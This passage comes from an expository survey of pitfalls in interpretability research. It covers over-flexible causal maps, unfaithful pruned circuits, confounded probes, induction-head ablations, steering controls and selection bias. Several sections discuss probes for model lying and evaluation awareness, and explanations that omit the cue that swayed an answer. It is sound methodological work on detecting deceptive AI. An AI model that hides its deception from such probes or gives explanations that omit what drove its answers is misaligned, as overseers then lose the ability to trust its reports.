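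Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that such maps can be learned. They used an IOI algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order (A, B, A, B) or in reverse (A, B, B, A). They trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

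Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. In a simpler task, a small network receives two pairs of inputs and decides whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the match to the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept intermediate results. The match was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear.

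Limiting the map to rotations makes the test at least partly informative again. In the 410M model, the score for rotations rose as the model learned IOI and approached 100% only once training was complete, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout. But researchers who use this limit are assuming that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which some networks don't always do. If they allow more flexible maps, they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

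Another safeguard is to test maps on names that were absent from training. The maps scored well on unseen sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with new ones. A map that had found the network's own representation of name order should have worked for any names. This test is easy to run and should be routine for flexible maps, though it will detect only maps that depend on details of the training data.

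### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Even linear maps can create the effect they are trained to find. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) trained one on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, with "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". English has no such rule, but patching with the trained map strongly shifted the verb in the intended direction. The map rotates the activation and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

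The map joined two directions, one that separates male subjects from female ones and one that changes the verb from singular to plural. It turned a difference along the first into a movement along the second. Both directions may be in ordinary use, unlike a dormant pathway, so the patched activation may look normal. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It proves that a linear map can create one whenever two such directions exist and the activations for each class are clustered tightly enough. It also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

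The paper's second example is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would believe that gender controls verb number. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and one might expect it to have a variable that records whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, setting that variable to "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. When the researchers ablated the two dimensions it had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The two dimensions can change the answer, but the model's addition hardly seems to depend on them. Other components might have compensated, as the paper acknowledges, and the model may still represent the carry in some other way.

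A more direct test is to move activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and record the output at each. For a real feature, the activations of each class should already lie in the region that produces that class's output. They did when the researchers trained the map on ordinary subject-verb agreement. In the two parasitic cases, both classes lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

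### Circuits chosen by training

Training can also determine which components belong to a circuit. Gao and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others. They then pruned the models for particular tasks by training a mask that selects which nodes to keep and fixes the rest at their average values. A node is a single number in an activation, such as the output of one neuron. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar language ability, and simple enough to read.

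One researcher informally re-examined the method in 2026 by training new weight-sparse models on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits were not faithful to the original models.

The first test used a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar score. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

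Some circuits for real tasks worked differently from the full model. To predict a pronoun, the full model used an attention head that attended back to the name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit succeeded because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node detected questions after pruning but not before, so an accurate description of the circuit would have been wrong about the full model.

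Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In prompts like "When Leo left, Mia thanked", the right continuation is "him", matching the first name. The pruning data contained only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to include, and many of these produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

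LayerNorm rescaling, which also contributes to self-repair, may be part of the explanation. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes that weakly favour the right answer can then give it a high probability. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling can't explain everything.

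These results are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' published circuits than they may seem. The re-examination mostly set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this gave smaller circuits, but its author later thought averages might have been more faithful. It also examined only the pruning method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights instead of pruned circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones were interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. So sparse training may still be useful even if this way of extracting circuits is unreliable.

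Gao and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly, but their paper includes a relevant test. When they ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance fell sharply. This is evidence that the full model needs those nodes for the task. It doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the circuit, which the re-examination disputes.

Several changes to pruning could make this failure less likely. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that zero and mean ablation can select circuits that compensate for the ablation instead of showing how the model normally works. It replaces pruned activations with ones from a corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer, so the circuit must succeed despite misleading information. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of an image model, trains each circuit to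 match the full model's decision, including its mistakes, and stops LayerNorm from amplifying a shrunken signal. Under this stricter procedure, pruning the model's weights made them more modular but did not simplify its computation.

Another proposal is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. Pruning can make two important nodes look unnecessary by ablating both when their effects cancel out. An adversary could expose the problem by ablating only one of them. The adversary needs some limits, such as having to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

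Similar problems can arise when researchers train a substitute for part of a network and then read the circuit from the substitute. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, imitates a model's MLP blocks with learned features that can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this method on a small logical network whose true circuit was known. That circuit worked in several steps, each using the result of the one before, but the transcoder could replace it with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

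## Confounding: crediting the wrong property or the wrong component

Researchers can misidentify a cause even when they haven't trained an intervention to produce the result they want. Properties of a prompt tend to occur together, and so do properties of attention heads, so researchers can measure one property when they mean to measure another. The closest term in epidemiology is confounding, which fits well for probes, less well when researchers credit one component with another's effect, and badly for components that every task needs.

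### Probes that read an accompanying property

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects lying. They collect 100 lies and 100 true statements from a model, but most of the lies come from prompts that ask it to play a role.

| | Role-play prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 |
| True statements | 10 | 90 |

A probe that detects only role-play will label every role-play statement a lie and every other statement true. It correctly labels 90 lies and 90 true statements of the 200 statements, so its accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy would still be 90% on a test set from the same source, even one a thousand times larger.

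A researcher can reveal the problem by testing the role-play detector on matched pairs, each containing a lie and a true statement from the same kind of prompt. The detector gives both statements the same label, so it is right about exactly one, and its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. But the researcher can form only 20 such pairs from the existing data, because it has only 10 true statements in role-play and 10 lies outside it. With only 40 statements, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so writing new prompts is usually better.

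The type of prompt is a confounder, like heart disease in the aspirin example, because it affects both the activations and whether the model lies. In both cases, matching works for the same reason, but it removes only the differences the researcher thought of. If the lies in the pairs are longer than the true statements, a probe that detects length could still score well.

Role-play is a plausible confound for lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on personas who contradict the facts, and reported spurious correlations and failures on role-play. One of the eight probes had been trained on role-play scenarios.

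A similar flaw affects another common design, in which researchers instruct a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The label records the instruction, not whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that such probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its true answers. It also included a good negative control, using inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions.

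The probes might instead detect an intention to deceive, which a model could represent before it says anything false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours this explanation because the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%. But a probe that responds to the wording of the instructions would also depend heavily on the system prompt. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need prompts that vary wording and intention separately.

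Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions and ordinary prompts look like chat, so a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent ability to recognise that it is being tested, may detect format instead of context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) partly separated the two in a two-by-two dataset and found that ordinary probes mostly tracked format. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which training on pairs that separated format from context recovered a genuine signal of context. Matched pairs can therefore improve probes as well as reveal flawed ones.

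### Three older warnings about probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the worry that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Its control tasks give every word an arbitrary label, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and a probe can do well on them only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one scores 60% on the control task and the other 90%, their selectivities are 35 and 5 points, and the first is better evidence about the activations. Several popular probes had low selectivity.

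The control task that CausalGym used for DAS is based on this idea. However, a control task wouldn't reveal that the detector was tracking role-play rather than lying. A simple probe for role-play would be bad at memorising arbitrary labels, so it would have high selectivity and still not detect lying.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model may encode a property that doesn't help with its task. They trained models on data in which a property such as tense could not help, for example because it was the same in every sentence, and probes could often recover the property anyway. Matched pairs don't show whether a model uses a property it encodes, so researchers have to intervene on the model. Detection and intervention can give different results. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting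 deception did not always go with success at controlling it.

The third warning concerns probes that use no labels. Contrast-consistent search, which other researchers had proposed in 2022 as a way to find what a model knows, presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that add up to 1 and are far from 50%:

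Loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

True and false answers satisfy this, but so does almost anything else that splits the questions in two. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and demonstrated it with irrelevant words. Suppose half the questions end in "banana" and the rest in "shed". A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 after "banana" and 0 after "shed", and gives "no" the reverse, has a loss of zero whatever the right answers are. In their experiments, the method often found the most prominent feature of the prompts, such as a distracting word or a character's stated opinion. The lie detectors described above use labels, which rules out arbitrary splits, but they can still pick up other properties that correlate with the labels.

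### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers can also credit one attention head with an effect that another produces. The best-documented dispute is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and raises that token's logit. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

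*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improvement rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. (A gain of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets about 1.5 times the probability.) One-layer models normally can't form induction heads and showed little improvement, but the improvement appeared when the researchers changed the architecture to let these models form them. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

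"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for large models and calls its evidence for them correlational. It also names a possible confounder. The period in training when induction heads form might also be when a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow both induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated heads in larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to learn from ten examples to recognise sequences like "A B A B", and its accuracy was 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour reduced this to 59.7%, not far above chance, while ablating as many random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. The heads with the strongest induction behaviour could also share some other property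 that explains the drop, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identified function-vector (FV) heads as a possible confound in ablations of induction heads. FV heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, replace one head's activation with its average over intact examples, and measure how much the right answer's probability rises. The paper compared FV heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the FV score. Ablating many heads with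 high induction scores will therefore remove some FV heads too.

To separate the two kinds of head, they ablated the heads that ranked highest on one score but spared any in the top 2% on the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as little as ablating random heads did, while ablating FV heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

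Epidemiologists call this method restriction. For example, they might study alcohol and lung cancer only among people who have never smoked. Each ablation is an experiment, but researchers don't assign induction scores to heads at random, so a comparison between kinds of head is still partly observational. The analogy with epidemiology is looser here than for probes because a single head can do both jobs, and researchers can't tell which job mattered by removing the head.

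Part of the disagreement arises because "in-context learning" referred to two different outcomes. Olsson and colleagues measured the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. FV heads mattered more for the other outcome.

The comparison probably favours FV heads, because researchers select them by their effect on answers in few-shot tasks but select induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using different tasks for selection and testing. Crosbie and Shutova also ran a test in which they left the induction heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy on the repetition task still fell to 65.3%. That supports induction as the mechanism,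 although FV heads may well read the example answers through the same attention pattern.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, also found that induction heads mattered. In their ordinary billion-parameter model, ablating the top 2% in each layer reduced scores on simple tasks learned from examples by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. They did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, so this can't settle the dispute. Their main result was that adding copying exercises to the training data increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve in-context learning. Ablating induction heads also did less harm after this training, which shows that a mechanism can become easier to detect without the model relying on it more.

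Induction heads might also matter during training even if the finished model can do without them. Yin and Steinhardt saw many FV heads start out as induction heads, but saw none change in the other direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded tokens it could have copied. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so copying fell because of which tokens were excluded, not how many.

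At the end of training, the researchers compared the models on 34 tasks whose answers can't be derived by copying, such as naming capitals. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers also excluded the right answer from the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary step towards this kind of learning, but the altered model did develop some weak induction heads, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

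The answer may also depend on how the model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One was ordinary, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied the same block of layers twice. As in Yin and Steinhardt's work, FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, and this held in all three models. But ablating larger shares of the induction heads did more damage to the grown and looped models than to the ordinary one. The evidence that FV heads matter is now fairly good, though the claim that induction heads hardly matter is less secure and probably shouldn't be extended to other architectures without a test.

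### Components that every task needs

Ablating a component that many tasks need can have a real effect on one of them and still reveal almost nothing about how the model performs it. The mistake is to describe the component as the mechanism of that one task. Epidemiologists wouldn't call this confounding, because the component does affect each task, just as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease.

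Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating other tasks' circuits. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate patching effects with little compute. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples.

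| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Gap with zero ablation (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between coarse and fine units is more convincing because it holds when the ablation method changes. The value of 5.4 is less informative than it looks, because with zero ablation the gap was about 13 points in each of the two Gemma 2 models and within about a point of zero in the other three.

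Most of these circuits mattered more than random components of the same number and type, but only tests on the other five tasks could show that they weren't specific to their own. They weren't specific because the circuits for different tasks overlapped. On average, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appeared in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23%, so the circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

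Neuron circuits have much less of this overlap, but few of their neurons recur from one example of a task to the next. There were exceptions for both kinds of component. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI didn't change accuracy on IOI. Ablating the heads and MLP blocks that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. SAE features behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested.

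A small gap can have several causes. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so ablating it may remove both the neurons that matter for addition and different ones that matter for IOI. Two tasks may also share a step. Li and Subramani suggest that models could reuse general operations such as retrieving a word from the prompt, in which case a shared component is a discovery rather than a failure. The gap also depends on which tasks the researcher compares. Off-target tasks that closely resemble the original will make even a good circuit look unspecific, and very different ones will make a vague circuit look precise. It helps to include both kinds and report their results separately.

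### Random directions as a control for steering

Adding any sufficiently large vector to the residual stream may disturb a model's output, so a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the steering direction represents the intended concept. The usual negative control is to add a random vector of the same length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why this comparison is worth making. The researchers used a direction from a probe to steer an OLMo model's stories towards or away from "social" events, with the same 100 random seeds in every condition. The effects below are in percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

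| Steering | Strength | Random direction minus no steering | Probe direction minus random direction | Probe direction minus no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | 16 | −6.6 | +23.7 | +17.1 |
| Away from social events | 16 | −6.6 | −17.8 | −24.4 |
| Towards social events | 32 | −7.8 | +33.9 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | 32 | −7.8 | −24.9 | −32.7 |

The probe direction clearly had an effect that the random direction didn't. But the random direction's effect was about a quarter of the apparent effect of steering away from social events. Without this control, a researcher would have concluded that steering works better away from social events than towards them, while the comparison with the random direction suggests the opposite.

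Random directions don't always have such a large effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes refusals by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating within a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect on five of the six models. The methods and behaviours differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that researchers have to measure the size of the disturbance in each setting.

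One random direction isn't enough to do that, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges. Another might have raised the number of social events. A single random control can also be misleading in ablation experiments. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared chosen heads with ten random sets from the same layers. On one task in a Pythia model, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38 points. Ablating the random sets lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a 73-point loss to a 1-point gain. Compared with only one of these sets, the chosen heads could have looked either uniquely important or less important than random heads.

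Dividing one effect by the other can also mislead. In another comparison from the same work, the chosen heads had 34 times the average effect of the random sets, but the random sets' average was only −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. A one-point change in that average would change the ratio enormously. It is safer to report the difference between the effects, along with the spread of the random sets' effects.

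A comparison with random directions is a fairly easy test to pass, even when many are used. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√768, or 0.036, along any given direction. If a behaviour depends on one direction, random vectors will barely affect it, and any vector that points even partly along that direction will seem effective by comparison. Random directions also tend to differ from the ones in which natural activations vary, so later layers may respond to them less.

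A stricter control is a direction built in the same way as the steering direction, but from shuffled labels or an unrelated concept. If a "politeness" direction and a "weather" direction of equal norm make answers equally polite, the result doesn't support the "politeness" label. This control still can't separate politeness from properties that usually accompany it, such as answer length, because a direction that changes both would still make answers more polite than any random or unrelated direction. Researchers therefore also need to measure off-target behaviours, though, as with matched pairs, they can check only for the side effects they think of.

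## Selection: examples, prompts and components chosen because they fit

A carefully run experiment can still mislead if researchers choose what to include because it fits their hypothesis. They must choose which text to read when naming a neuron, which prompts to keep, and which attention heads to report. Some of the resulting errors closely match what epidemiologists call selection bias, while others resemble it only loosely.

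### Naming a neuron from its strongest activations

To work out what a neuron or SAE feature does, researchers often run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that most strongly activate that neuron or feature, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

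The researchers then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random and which contained sentences that strongly activated a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets. Random directions in the activation space also produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

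Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, where sentences with similar meanings are close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to share a topic, but the topic depends on the dataset. Similarly, Norway's most northerly towns are in the Arctic and Chile's are in a desert, but "north" means neither cold nor dry. Some associations were stable across datasets. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, the word became steadily more frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, or steadily less frequent in all four. This is far more than chance would produce, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such associations.

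A neuron can also respond to different things at different strengths. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes one that activates most strongly for snow and more weakly for dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes another that responds mainly to science and technology near its average activation, to some business topics at the top of its range, and to some sport at the bottom.

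Naming a neuron from its top activations only loosely resembles selection bias in epidemiology. It is like describing a disease from patients in intensive care. The description may be accurate for those patients but wrong for most people with the disease. This is closer to a failure of transportability than to a false association.

Automated scoring can hide the problem if it uses the same kind of examples. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations from the best-scoring 0.6%. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations,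 and only 50% of the text that activated the neurons fitted the explanations. The paper also found no evidence that the neurons caused the model to use the concepts named in their explanations.

They give an example of how a wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is only about 0.5%, so the explanation will probably get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

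Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters for SAE features. They wrote explanations from different samples of activating passages, then tested them on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range and 100 that didn't activate the feature. For "detection" in the table, a model judges whether a passage activates the feature. For "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. "Embedding" compares the explanation and the passage as vectors. Random explanations score 0.51.

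| Passages used to write the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Explanations based on only the strongest activations scored slightly lower on average, and no lower on the embedding score. But they were too narrow. They were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, and worse at recognising those that activated it weakly. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on only the strongest activations would have missed this.

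How researchers build test items can also inflate scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. Neuronpedia cuts each example around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. Always predicting the middle token, without reading the explanation, gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. In the fuzzing test, examples that don't activate the feature have an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for those that do. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens, given how many the non-activating examples have, reached 96.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the explanations.

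This doesn't show that the language models used these cues, and removing the marking cues didn't change the score of the one model that Chen checked. The explanations also contained real information. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it was given the right explanation, and at 0.01 when it was given another feature's. But a score of 84% is still hard to interpret without the score of a rule that ignores the explanation.

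### Publishing the cases that worked

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The researchers compute it from a cross-layer transcoder that replaces the model's MLP blocks, then test it by altering the same features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

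"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". It openly states that the published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The figure of a quarter is rough, because the researchers found the success rate hard to quantify and insight is a matter of judgement.

Lindsey and colleagues defend the selection by calling the examples "existence proofs". One good case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, regardless of how many other poems the researchers tried. They found features for planned words in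 about half the poems they investigated.

Relying on a single case is defensible as long as that case is sound. But a researcher who searches enough prompts will eventually find one where chance makes an intervention appear to work. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling features before measuring the effects of altering them. They also tried to run validation experiments only after choosing their cases, so that the results wouldn't determine which cases they published.

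But existence proofs can't show how common a mechanism is. Suppose a researcher studies 100 prompts and understands 25 of them, 20 of which involve two-step reasoning. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 20% (if none of the other 75 involve it) to 95% (if all of them do). An estimate of 80% (20 out of 25) is justified only if the method is as likely to succeed on prompts with two-step reasoning as on those without. This is unlikely for attribution graphs. They take the model's attention patterns as given, so they are probably better at revealing mechanisms that depend on MLP features than those that depend on where the model attends.

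Lindsey and colleagues write in the paper that the model "routinely" reasons in several steps internally, and that parallel mechanisms are the norm. They may be right, and their experience extends well beyond the published examples, but readers can't check claims about frequency against cases that the researchers chose because they worked.

The defence doesn't cover claims of absence either. If researchers search a model for deceptive reasoning with this method and find none, the reasoning could still occur in the three quarters of prompts they don't understand. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and say that failing to find problems would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

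The nearest medical equivalent is a case report, which can show that a drug can cause a reaction but not how many patients will have it.

### Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, because they want to know how it succeeds. Discarding them can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated parts of the network.

Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer. Each is active on half of all prompts, independently of the other. The model is right if at least one route is active and wrong otherwise.

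| Route A | Route B | Share of all prompts | Answer | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 25% | Right | 33% |
| Active | Inactive | 25% | Right | 33% |
| Inactive | Active | 25% | Right | 33% |
| Inactive | Inactive | 25% | Wrong | 0% |

Across all prompts, route B is active half the time, whether or not route A is. Among right answers, route B is still active half the time when route A is active, but it is always active when route A isn't, so the correlation between the routes changes from 0 to −0.5. A researcher who saw only the right answers might conclude that route B is a backup that switches on when route A is inactive, like the backup heads in the IOI circuit, although neither route responds to the other.

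This is selection bias in the epidemiological sense. Correctness is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Filtering on correctness creates an association between the two routes, much as recruiting controls with hip fractures created one between oestrogen and heart attacks. Testing more prompts doesn't remove this bias.

The filter also changes averages. Route B is active on 50% of all prompts but 67% of those with right answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive a formula for this gap. If B is 1 when route B is active and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, then

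Gap = Cov(B, C) / P(C = 1)

In the example, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.167, the difference between 50% and 67%.

Pan and Pan applied the formula to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than to circuits. They intervened on the reasoning in arithmetic problems and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the answer changed appropriately 7.4 percentage points more often among problems the model had originally got right than among all 1,000 problems. The gap was positive for all four models they tested. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap in GLM-5.3, which suggests that part of it arose because keeping only the problems a model got right favours easy ones. They detected no use of shortcuts in these runs, so the gap isn't an observed case of two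 competing routes.

Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly is appropriate when the question is what the model does when it succeeds. An ablation then gives an accurate effect for those prompts. The error is to extend the result to all prompts or to interpret a correlation within the filtered set as a connection between components. Filtering also matters little when the model is nearly always right. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of IOI sentences, so discarding the rest can change the share of sentences with any given property by at most 0.7 percentage points. On a task with 60% accuracy, the change could be as large as 40 points.

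### Filtering on something that happens after the intervention

If researchers filter prompts by something the intervention can change, they may compare different prompts with and without the intervention. Filtering by the model's original answer at least avoids this problem.

Suppose 100 prompts each contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the intact model follows the hint every time but mentions it in only 20 of its explanations. Ablating a head stops the model from following the hint on 50 of the 80 prompts where it didn't mention the hint, but doesn't change which explanations mention it. Across all prompts, the model mentions the hint 20% of the time with or without the ablation. But a researcher who looks only at runs where the model followed the hint will see the rate double, from 20 out of 100 to 20 out of 50, and may conclude that the head suppresses honest explanations.

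Eftekharizadeh (2026) faced this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether models explain their answers by reusing the computation that produced them or by constructing a plausible story afterwards. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh then altered activations to test whether the computation behind the explanations depended on it.

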